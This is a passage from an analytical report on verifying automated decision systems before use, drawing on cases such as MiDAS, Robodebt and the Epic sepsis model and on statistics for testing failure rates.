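An agency manager testified that CSG, the consulting firm managing the project, mainly kept the work on schedule and within budget and made sure that MiDAS had the functions the agency had requested. This was a check of conformance, whereas validation would have meant checking whether those functions could identify fraud. CSG had also advised that an examiner should review each decision the system recommended, but the agency let MiDAS issue findings without that review. In a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded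 testimony from an agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said that apart from an occasional hiccup "it did what we thought it was to do". She may well have been right, because the fault lay in the agency's requirements.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early, partial review found 93% of the unemployment fraud findings it examined were wrong. The full review, which is a better guide, covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The state began refunding more than $20.8 million.

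The 85% failure rate applies only to people whom MiDAS had accused of fraud, because the review looked at no one else. Most of the people the reviewers cleared had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. A program that only flagged possible overpayments for an examiner would have had a much better record on the same data.

The 44% also shows that adding a person did not fix the problem. Staff could decide a case themselves, but they applied the same rules. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of these cases, traced 72% of the reversals to the agency's practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits therefore seemed to have been working the whole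 time.

Raji and colleagues describe Brian Russell, a father of two, who filed for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. The system's staff warned the director that it was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions turned off in August 2015. By then the backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000. State auditors later found that judges had upheld only 8% of the misrepresentation findings that reached them. The US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal rules, and Michigan banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Victims also sued individual officials, but in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law.

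Checking the system beforehand would have taken little work. A lawyer could have read the rules in a few days and seen that they treated a claimant's silence as intent to commit fraud. The agency could also have run the rules on old files and investigated a random sample of the findings. If 85% were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain 17 wrong findings on average, and the chance of finding ten or fewer would be about 1 in 4,000. Even at a full day per case, one examiner could have finished the sample in a month. The examiner would have had to contact claimants and apply the legal test of fraud, because an examiner who averaged the wages as the program did would have repeated its errors.

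### Two Australian welfare systems

Australia's federal government used averaging on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits and recover the money. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered the whole year. The scheme spread a year's income evenly across its fortnights and raised debts when the result did not match what people had reported.

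Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefit for the other half:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What the student earned and reported | $1,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed | $500 | $500 |

The student reported every dollar correctly but now appears to have hidden $500 in each fortnight on benefit. Peter Whiteford examined the method for the royal commission on Robodebt. He wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it was especially inaccurate for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

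Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and later agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

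According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not calculate income as the law required. The government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Some people may still have owed money, but averaging could not establish who did.

Anyone with a year of one casual worker's payslips could have found the fault in an afternoon. Measuring how often it mattered would have taken a few hundred sets of payslips, a small expense for a scheme that pursued hundreds of thousands of people. Robodebt also continued despite warnings. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice questioning whether it was legal. Tribunals ruled against averaging in individual cases, and the published record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The scheme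 ran for almost three more years. During that time, the people who received the notices had to prove the system wrong, and many of them had little money and few records. A requirement to verify the system first would have made the department show that it worked before using it.

A second Australian system failed after a change in the law. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who persistently miss interviews or fail to apply for jobs. The law used to require officials to cut or cancel payments in these cases, but a 2022 amendment made a person consider the job seeker's circumstances first, as AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* explains. Nobody updated the computer system to match, so it went on working as designed, much as the controller at Norwich Road did after the trains had changed.

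The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* that the automatic cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024 were unlawful. There were at least 964 of these cancellations, and further errors cancelled another 45 people's payments after the government had announced a pause, according to the Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025). These figures count cancellations made without the required human judgement. They do not show how many people should have kept their payments, because some officials might have reached the same decision after considering the case.

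The employment department could have checked the system by comparing the amended law with the steps in the program, or by entering one invented job seeker with a good excuse and seeing whether the case reached a person. That would have taken only days. Fixing or pausing the system would have cost more. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department had draft legal advice about the risk by March 2024 but carried on, and that the Ombudsman said it should have acted at once. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* commits the department to removing automated decisions during 2026 wherever the law requires.

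### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

The Epic sepsis model supports decisions rather than making them, but it is relevant here because hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had properly evaluated it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. To warn staff early, the model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

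Epic Systems, the medical records company that made the sepsis prediction model, had checked it and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom about 12% had sepsis.

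The two results differ because the researchers and the company defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician intervened, so the model was partly predicting what clinicians already suspected. Epic had therefore tested the model against a target that was of little use to a doctor who wanted an early warning. Epic disputed the study, but later research reached a similar conclusion. When a Michigan team used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

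The 2021 study counted missed cases and false alerts, not deaths, so it does not show how many patients were harmed. It used ten months of the hospital's own records and the model's scores. A hospital could have collected the same evidence before relying on the model by running it with the scores hidden from staff. That would have taken some months and a small research team, but no patient's care would have depended on the model during the test.

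In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version in all four. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Even at the right threshold, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

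The 2026 study also shows a practical reason to verify a system before use. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. A silent test before adoption would have avoided the problem.

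### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish researchers tested a narrow use of AI in a randomised trial. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists read it. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

The researchers checked for safety after the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, with false positives at 1.5% in both groups. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then reported on about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with two radiologists alone. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the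 software, though that difference could be due to chance.

The trial tested decision support, not an autonomous decision system. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the software determined only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The result therefore does not show that the software could safely read mammograms alone. It also applies only to version 1.7, the version used in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, so an update could change which women get a second reader.

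This check took far more time and effort than reading Michigan's rules or a few payslips, because it needed a very large number of women and the researchers had to wait to see which cancers appeared between screenings. But the women in the comparison group still had two radiologists, so they kept their usual protection while the researchers gathered evidence.

### Why no failure rate follows

These cases don't show how often unverified systems fail. Michigan's system and Robodebt are well documented because they went badly wrong, and nobody holds an inquiry into an untested program that works. There is no count of successes to compare with the 283 failures that Raji and colleagues studied. Other failures never become public, especially in private companies, where an auditor or a court may never see the records. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than these cases suggest.

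Some of the checks would also have been harder than they look in hindsight. The faults in both averaging schemes were simple enough to find by hand, but the voice recognition evidence against foreign students was much harder to assess. Experts still disagreed about its error rate after the students had lost their visas.

The cases also don't prove that a test would have prevented the harm. Officials in both countries carried on after receiving warnings, and they might have ignored a bad test result too. Raji and colleagues mention a facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority that had a reported error rate of 100%, and the authority still went ahead with the programme.

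## What makes a purpose narrow and clear enough to verify?

Some checks are quick, as a check of Robodebt would have been, and others need a trial as large as the Swedish one on breast screening. For some jobs, no amount of time or money would be enough to verify the decisions. For example, an official who refuses an asylum claim may never learn whether the refusal was right.

How easily a system can be verified depends more on the job than on the software. Verification is easiest when the job is narrow enough that people can list the situations the system will meet and the actions it may take. People must also be able to tell a right decision from a wrong one, and in many narrow jobs they can't.

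### What narrowness buys

A narrow job has fewer kinds of input. The barrier controller at Hixon needed little input beyond the train's position, while a self-driving car has to interpret anything that might appear on a road.

A narrow job also permits fewer actions, which limits the damage. If a shop lets a program issue refunds of up to £20, and no more than 100 a day, the shop cannot lose more than £2,000 a day on those refunds. The worst case may still be terrible, as it was at Hixon, where the controller could only open and close the road. But people can work out the worst case in advance and decide how much evidence to require.

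People can also write a complete specification for a narrow job. The one for the barrier takes a few lines. A complete specification of good driving would have to cover a ball rolling into the road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and countless other cases.

The number of situations grows much faster than the number of conditions. A car that may drive by day or night, on wet or dry roads, faces four combinations. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number, so n conditions give 2ⁿ combinations. If testing one combination takes a minute, the work grows like this:

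| Yes-or-no conditions | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 2,000 years |

A company that keeps its cars away from rain, darkness, snow, freeways and six other conditions no longer has to vary ten of the thirty conditions in its tests, which cuts the verification time from 2,000 years to two.

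An agent's choices multiply in the same way. If it takes four steps and chooses from five actions at each step, it can follow 5⁴, or 625, paths. With ten steps and twenty actions at each step, it can follow about ten trillion.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because many combinations never occur and others make no difference. Testers can skip combinations if they can show that the conditions do not affect one another. They can't just assume this, because conditions can combine to cause a failure, as they did at Norwich Road. Restricting the program also helps in proving things about it, since no general method can settle every question about every program.

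### Keeping the system inside its limits

A narrowly defined purpose may not stay narrow in use. For example, Amazon gave police advice on facial recognition that went unread. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that restrictions have to appear in interfaces and staff procedures, because a limit stated only in technical documents may have little effect.

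For AI agents, *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. Inside the envelope the agent acts. At the edge it asks a person, and outside it must either refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing. In its simplest form, the envelope is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}.

Here A contains every action the agent could take, and D contains those that pass four tests. Each action in D must fit the task as people defined it (σ), rest on permitted evidence (ε), follow a permitted procedure (π) and fall within the authority the institution granted (ι).

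The paper's example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the new fare is at most 200 higher. It must use the current travel policy and seat information less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits, it can hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It must ask about a fare increase close to 200, and it must not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

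This gives the tester much less to check. Nobody can list every trip that might go wrong, but outside the envelope the correct behaviour is always to stop and refer the case, so one line of the specification covers every situation its writers didn't foresee, as long as the agent detects that it has left the envelope.

Recognizing when a rule applies is the weak point. A booking system can enforce a fare cap by comparing two numbers, and it can refuse the purchase whatever the agent has concluded. But the example also tells the agent to refer any trip with a "visa risk", which someone or something has to identify. If the agent's own model does this, the boundary is only as reliable as the model. *Toward a Science of Intent* suggests rewording the rules without changing their meaning and measuring how much the set of permitted actions changes. If the agent would buy the ticket under one wording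 but ask first under another, its boundary is not firm.

Permitted steps can also add up to something forbidden. An employee may be allowed to draft and approve payments, but not to approve a payment they drafted. Ten rebookings that each cost 200 more may together exceed a budget, even if each one alone would not. The envelope therefore needs limits on sequences and totals as well as on single actions. Adding a tool to the agent creates a new envelope, which the old evidence may not cover.

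An agent could avoid every violation by asking about everything, but it would be useless, so the paper proposes measuring both unauthorised actions and needless questions. It reports no experiments, and Maximiliano Armesto and Christophe Kolb, who wrote it, are executives of a company that develops such systems. Nobody yet knows how well envelopes of this kind would work in an ordinary office.

### Conditions on the outcome

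The Public Safety Assessment, which some American courts use at bail hearings, is about as narrow as a decision tool can be. It scores defendants on their age and a few facts about their criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. Yet it is very hard to say how often the recommendation is right, because the outcome is hard to judge.

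To verify a purpose, people need an outcome that:

- they can observe;
- arrives soon enough to act on;
- they can judge by a standard they accept;
- they can learn from somewhere other than the system;
- keeps the same relation to the inputs over time.

Asylum decisions can almost never be checked against what happens afterward, as Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020) explain in *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*. If a country accepts a claim, nobody can find out what would have happened to the person if it had refused. If it refuses, officials rarely learn what happened after the person went home. Even if they hear that the person came to harm, they may not be able to tell whether the harm was persecution covered by refugee law.

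A purpose is easier to verify when its results arrive before the system changes. An employer that uses a system to predict whether people will stay for a year has to wait a year to check each prediction. If the supplier updates the model every three months, those results come from a model that is four versions old.

To check a decision against an accepted standard, people can compare it either with model cases whose answers experts have settled or with what other decision-makers would do. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026) calls these the gold standard and the community standard. Immigration judging in the United States seems to have little of either. One influential study found that individual judges in Los Angeles granted between 9% and 81% of Chinese applicants' claims, and many people concluded that the result depended on which judge an applicant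 was assigned.

Auerbach and Sobel think this conclusion went too far. Some judges get different kinds of cases from others, and grant rates are a poor measure of agreement. Two judges who each accept half of all claims might agree on every case or on none. Using 92,218 applications from 2007 to 2014, they compared each judge only with others who could have received the same case. They found limited disparity between judges and substantial potential agreement. The agreement is "potential" because only one judge decided each case, so Auerbach and Sobel had to make assumptions about how another judge would have read the evidence.

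Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that even perfect agreement would not show that the judges were right, because all of them might make the same mistake. Chen and Eagel, in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, built a model that correctly classified 82% of American asylum rulings. This figure similarly measures how well the model predicts judges, not whether their rulings were right, and a model that copied every judge's errors would score higher. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical*, faced the same shortage of ground truth when they tried three machine-learning methods on more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions.

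Child protection shows why a system's predictions should be checked against outcomes determined outside the system. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, discuss tools that help hotline staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A tool might predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home, but the agency using the tool also influences that result. Researchers who studied one such tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, also looked at hospital records and found that children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. This is better evidence because the agency doesn't decide which children doctors treat.

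A second measure helps less if it has the same flaw as the first. An agency might count repeat reports about a family, but Coston and colleagues note that poorer families and families of colour attract more reports regardless of the real risk to the child.

Stability is hard to achieve partly because people respond to the system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions such as loans and school admissions, in which the policy can change what people do next. If applicants learn that an employer's software favours long stays in previous jobs, some will leave short jobs off their CVs. The software's past accuracy is then less reliable evidence of how well it will assess the next applicants.

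### Three kinds of validity

Social scientists have long had to ask whether a questionnaire or test measures what they think it does, and they call this validity. Coston and colleagues apply the idea to decision algorithms, as do Mukundan and colleagues. Both distinguish three kinds:

- Construct validity means that the output measures the thing people say it measures.
- Internal validity means that the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting where researchers studied it.
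- External validity means that the relationship also holds for the people, places and times in which the system will work.

Construct validity is a large part of what this report calls validation, and external validity concerns the operating domain.

Mukundan and colleagues compare two systems. One checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the retina. The other predicts how long a job applicant would stay in the job, and managers read a low score as a sign that the applicant lacks diligence.

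The eye system has a good claim to construct validity because the disease has a clinical definition and produces damage that a specialist can see in the same photograph. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues compared such software with the judgements of ophthalmologists and found that it correctly classified a high share of both diseased and healthy eyes. Specialists disagree about some photographs, but researchers can measure and reduce this disagreement by having several specialists grade each one.

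Diligence has no such connection to the data. People leave jobs because of low pay, bad managers or a sick parent. Even if the software correctly predicts that 100 employees will leave within a year, perhaps 80 of them lacked diligence, or perhaps ten did and the other 90 had a terrible manager. The employer's records would be the same in both cases.

Mukundan and colleagues state the problem in general terms. Let o be everything on record and z the hidden trait. Any account of how the two go together has the form

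p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o),

where p(o) is how often each kind of record occurs and q(z | o) is how likely the trait is, given the record. The data can reveal p(o) exactly and still leave q completely open. A million more employment records would not help. The employer would need a different kind of evidence, or a good reason to rule out some of the explanations.

Internal validity can fail even when every measurement is sound. Suppose a university predicts students' results (Y) from their test scores (X₁), and that the quality of their schools (X₂) affects both. If the true relationship is

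Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε,

where ε is the unexplained remainder, a university that leaves out the schools will estimate the effect of test scores as

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

The last term is the part of the schools' effect that the scores pick up. If β₁ is 0.3, β₂ is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.4, the university's estimate is 0.5, and two fifths of it comes from schooling. The scores still predict results, but it is a mistake to read a low score as a low capacity to learn and then refuse a student because of it.

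The eye system still needs more evidence of external validity, because a clinic may have older cameras or different patients. Mukundan and colleagues describe research on software that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its performance varied between hospitals, and it could use clues about which hospital an image came from. Testing on more images from the same hospitals would not have revealed this, because those images would have contained the same clues.

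### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" before relying on a system for important decisions. European law looks to a system's "intended purpose", while the Validity Case deals separately with each claim that a decision depends on. The institution has to answer seven questions:

1. What claim will support the decision?
2. Do the observations support that meaning?
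3. What could undermine the inference?
4. Why does the evidence apply to these people in this setting?
5. How much reliance does it justify?
6. Who must answer a challenge?
7. What changes would require a new check or a halt?

An assessor, independent when the stakes are high, then reaches one of four findings. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, the institution can collect more, narrow the use or wait. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may go ahead with only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must stop relying on it and reconsider past decisions.

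In their worked example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically when a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The proposal contains three claims: that these applicants will leave, that they lack diligence, and that rejecting them will improve recruitment. The employer has evidence only for the first, and it comes from people hired under the old process. The employer would have to drop the claim about diligence, including from the reasons it gives applicants. It could not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence about all applicants and about the effects of the policy.

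The proposal sets no minimum accuracy. It leaves the assessor to decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. Two assessors could therefore reach different findings about the same system. Mukundan and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether assessors are consistent and whether decisions improve. The proposal's most useful feature is that it makes the employer separate the claims, because a strong result for one can otherwise make the others seem more credible.

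### When outcomes are missing

The employer also lacks evidence about the applicants it didn't hire. Suppose 1,000 people apply and staff hire 400 of them. The employer later runs a program on the old applications and finds that it correctly predicts how 360 of the 400 hires (90%) turned out. Nobody knows how the other 600 would have done in the job.

If the program is wrong about all 600, its accuracy over all the applicants is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. If it is right about all of them, the figure is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. The records fit either result and everything in between. In general, if people see a share s of the outcomes and the system is right on a share a of those, its overall accuracy lies between

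sa and sa + (1 − s).

The gap is 1 − s, here 60 percentage points, and more applications don't shrink it if the hiring rate stays the same. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court only learns whether a defendant would return if the judge releases that defendant.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which people see the outcomes of a quarter of all cases, and half of those outcomes are good and half bad. One program always predicts a good outcome and another always predicts a bad one, so they look equally accurate. If every hidden outcome is good, the first program is right 87.5% of the time and the second 12.5%. If every hidden outcome is bad, the figures are reversed.

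Comparing a system with the people it would replace is easier than measuring its accuracy. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that made very small loans. When loan officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officers had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Loans that both would have refused didn't affect the comparison, because the officers and the software were either both right or both wrong.

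In the hiring example, suppose the program would also have rejected 450 of the 600 applicants the staff rejected, and accepted the other 150. Suppose too that 300 of the 400 people hired did well, so the staff were right about 300 of them, and that the program was right about 360. The program is then ahead by 60. The 150 disputed applicants could put it another 150 ahead or set it back by 150. Across all 1,000 applicants, it is therefore between 9 percentage points worse than the staff and 21 points better. That range is 30 points wide instead of 60, but the employer still can't tell from it which to use.

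People can narrow the range by assuming something about the hidden cases. Mansouri limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and visible cases that look alike on paper. People can put a similar limit on the program's accuracy. Among the people hired, the odds that the program is right are 9 to 1. If the odds for everyone else are between half and twice as high, its overall accuracy is between about 85% and 93%. But no one can tell from the hiring records whether a factor of two is reasonable. Staff may have rejected people for reasons they never wrote down, which could make the two groups very different.

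It is better to find the missing outcomes where they exist. A hospital may not know what happened to patients who went elsewhere for treatment, but it can ask the other hospitals. To test how to choose which cases to follow up, Mansouri hid the outcomes of loans whose repayment was known. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when he chose the most informative cases, but only 16% when he chose at random.

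Rejected applicants have no outcome to check, because they never did the job. The employer could hire some of them at random to find out whether the program was right. If it hired 60 of the 600 and the program had judged 42 of them correctly, the program's overall accuracy would be roughly 78%, give or take about 7 points. An employer might accept some bad hires, but a court could hardly release defendants at random when a judge considers them dangerous.

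In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. The judge still made every decision. The records show which released defendants went on to offend or miss court, but not how many of those given cash bail would have done neither if released. Random selection solves this problem because the groups with and without the assessment should contain about the same number of defendants who would have offended if released.

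For example, suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, the same unknown number T would offend if released. In the first group, the judge doesn't see the score and sets bail for 300 people, and 100 of those released offend. So T − 100 of the people given bail would have offended, and the other 300 − (T − 100), or 400 − T, did not need it. Adding the 100 mistaken releases gives 500 − T errors. In the second group, the judge sees the score and sets bail for 250 people, and 110 of those released offend. The same calculation gives 470 − T errors, so the score prevented 30 errors, whatever the value of T.

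In interim data from 1,891 cases, the real trial found no significant improvement, and the judge's error rate was about the same with and without the score. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of the cases decided without seeing it, usually because the recommendation was harsher. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced more errors in predicting both missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have set bail for more people who did not need it. These results come from one county and one scoring tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model did worse than the judge, but models have changed so much since 2024 that this is weak evidence about current ones.

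In some cases the decision also changes the outcome. Suppose that 40% of a group of families will come to harm without help, but only 10% will if the agency investigates and offers support. If the agency has always investigated such families, its records show a risk of 10%. A program trained on those records will rate the families as safe and recommend against investigating them, and the risk will rise to 40%. Coston and colleagues warn that a program can screen out the families that investigation helps most.

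### Six purposes compared

The table applies the conditions to six jobs. The entries are rough judgements about typical uses, and a particular system could do better or worse.

| Purpose | Can people observe the outcome? | How soon? | Is there an accepted standard? | Does the answer come from outside the system? | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Yes, as the distance between the aircraft | Within minutes | Yes, a minimum distance | Yes, from radar | Mostly |
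| Screening photographs for diabetic eye disease | Yes, if specialists examine the same eyes | Days | Mostly, though specialists sometimes disagree | Yes, if they do not see the software's answer | Mostly, but cameras and patients vary |
| Approving loans | Only for loans that someone approves | Months or years | Yes, repayment | Yes, from payment records | It changes with the economy |
| Hiring people who will stay | Only for people hired | A year or more | Yes for staying, no for diligence | Partly, since managers may treat people with low scores differently | It changes with pay and working conditions |
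| Predicting reoffending | Only for people released, and only if police detect the crime | Months or years | Disputed, because an arrest does not prove a crime | Partly, since police choose whom to watch | It changes with policing |
| Deciding asylum claims | Hardly ever | Years, if at all | A legal definition exists, but applying it takes judgement | Rarely, beyond another official's opinion | It changes with events abroad |

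A good result in one column cannot make up for a bad one in another. Repayment is a clear standard, but it can't be measured for loans that were never made. Mukundan and colleagues also warn against averaging such results into one score, which could hide a serious weakness.

People can sometimes make a job in the table easier to verify by changing the job. Collisions between aircraft are too rare to count, for example, but engineers can measure how close two aircraft came in every encounter, including simulated ones. An immigration office could have a program check whether an asylum applicant applied within a year of arriving, which requires only comparing two dates, provided that the arrival date is on record. That check is a small part of an asylum case, and it would not determine whether the applicant faces persecution.

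### The risk of measuring the wrong thing

A serious objection is that if people may automate only what they can check, institutions have a reason to redefine their work as whatever is easy to measure. They may then get systems that score well but don't serve the work's original purpose.

Some American health programs, for example, used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Cost is precise, easy to observe and available for everyone. But Black patients had worse access to care, so less had been spent on treating them, and the programs underestimated how ill they were.

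Mukundan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 solved more practice problems, but then did worse than other students when working without it. A version designed to tutor largely avoided this harm. A school that counted only correct answers during practice would have considered the ordinary version a success.

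The British government's promotion of its new asylum tools raises the same worry. According to a commentary published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, officials say that a program that summarises interviews saves 23 minutes per transcript and one that searches for country information saves 37 minutes. It is much harder to measure whether a summary has lost the detail that would have made a claim believable. A hospital study of 100 emergency visits, cited by Mukundan and colleagues, looked for this kind of error and found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries left out something clinically relevant and 42% contained something invented, although the average potential for harm was low. Newer models may do better, but measuring the time saved would not show whether they do.

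Part of the answer is that all these systems would fail validation. A program that predicts cost accurately meets its specification, but validation tests whether cost is a good measure of need. Checking the measure against independent evidence, as researchers did with the hospital records of injured children, can reveal a mismatch between the measure and the purpose. So can testing people after the help is removed, as Bastani and colleagues did.

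The objection still has some force. Validation depends on somebody noticing that a measure is poor, and an institution that has already bought the system may not check carefully. Automating a verified task can also leave officials less time for the rest of the job. If a program checks dates in seconds, managers may expect the official to decide the whole claim faster, although the hard part takes as long as before.

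Dropping the demand for verification would not solve this, because a system without a good measure can miss its aim just as badly without anyone knowing. For asylum claims, Evans Cameron and colleagues suggest using AI to show officials how uncertain their predictions are, while leaving the decisions to people. They add that this would help refugees only if the law gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, because otherwise revealing more doubt would lead to more refusals. Officials may not decide well either. One Canadian adjudicator heard two members of the same family a few hours apart, with the same evidence and the same fears, and reached opposite conclusions.

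## How much testing is enough?

Testers can calculate how many cases they need to check if they can count failures. A railway can count late barriers and a hospital can count the diseased eyes its software missed, but an asylum office can't count its wrong decisions. The number of cases needed depends mainly on how rare failures have to be. A few hundred may be enough for a program that sorts applications by date, while directly testing an aircraft's flight controls could take hundreds of thousands of years.

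### What a clean record shows

If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on 3% of cases would get 100 cases right in a row about 4.8% of the time.

By convention, testers rule out a failure rate if a system with that rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The borderline rate satisfies

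(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the system fails once, the tester must add the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side of the first equation, which raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

| Cases tested | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | After one failure | After two failures |
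|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.047% | 0.063% |

If the system fails once in 1,000 cases, it needs about 580 more cases without a failure to bring the upper limit on its failure rate back to 0.3%. If engineers fix the fault instead, they have a new system, which needs its own 1,000 cases without a failure unless they can show that the fix changed nothing else.

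The 95% confidence describes the test, but people can easily misread it as a 95% chance that this particular system is good enough. Imagine that 100 suppliers each submit a program for a test of 100 cases. Ten of the programs are perfect and 90 fail on 3% of cases. All ten perfect programs and about four of the bad ones pass, so nearly a third of the programs that pass are bad.

Repeated attempts weaken the test further. A supplier who submits ten different programs, each with a failure rate of 3%, has a 39% chance of at least one passing. A buyer who sees only that pass will think it is much stronger evidence than it is.

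A strict test also rejects good systems. Suppose an office allows a failure rate of 0.3% and requires 1,000 test cases without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases, a third of the allowed rate, will pass just 37% of the time. The office could instead test about 3,050 cases and allow up to four failures. This test would be just as strict with bad systems, but the good one would pass about 81% of the time.

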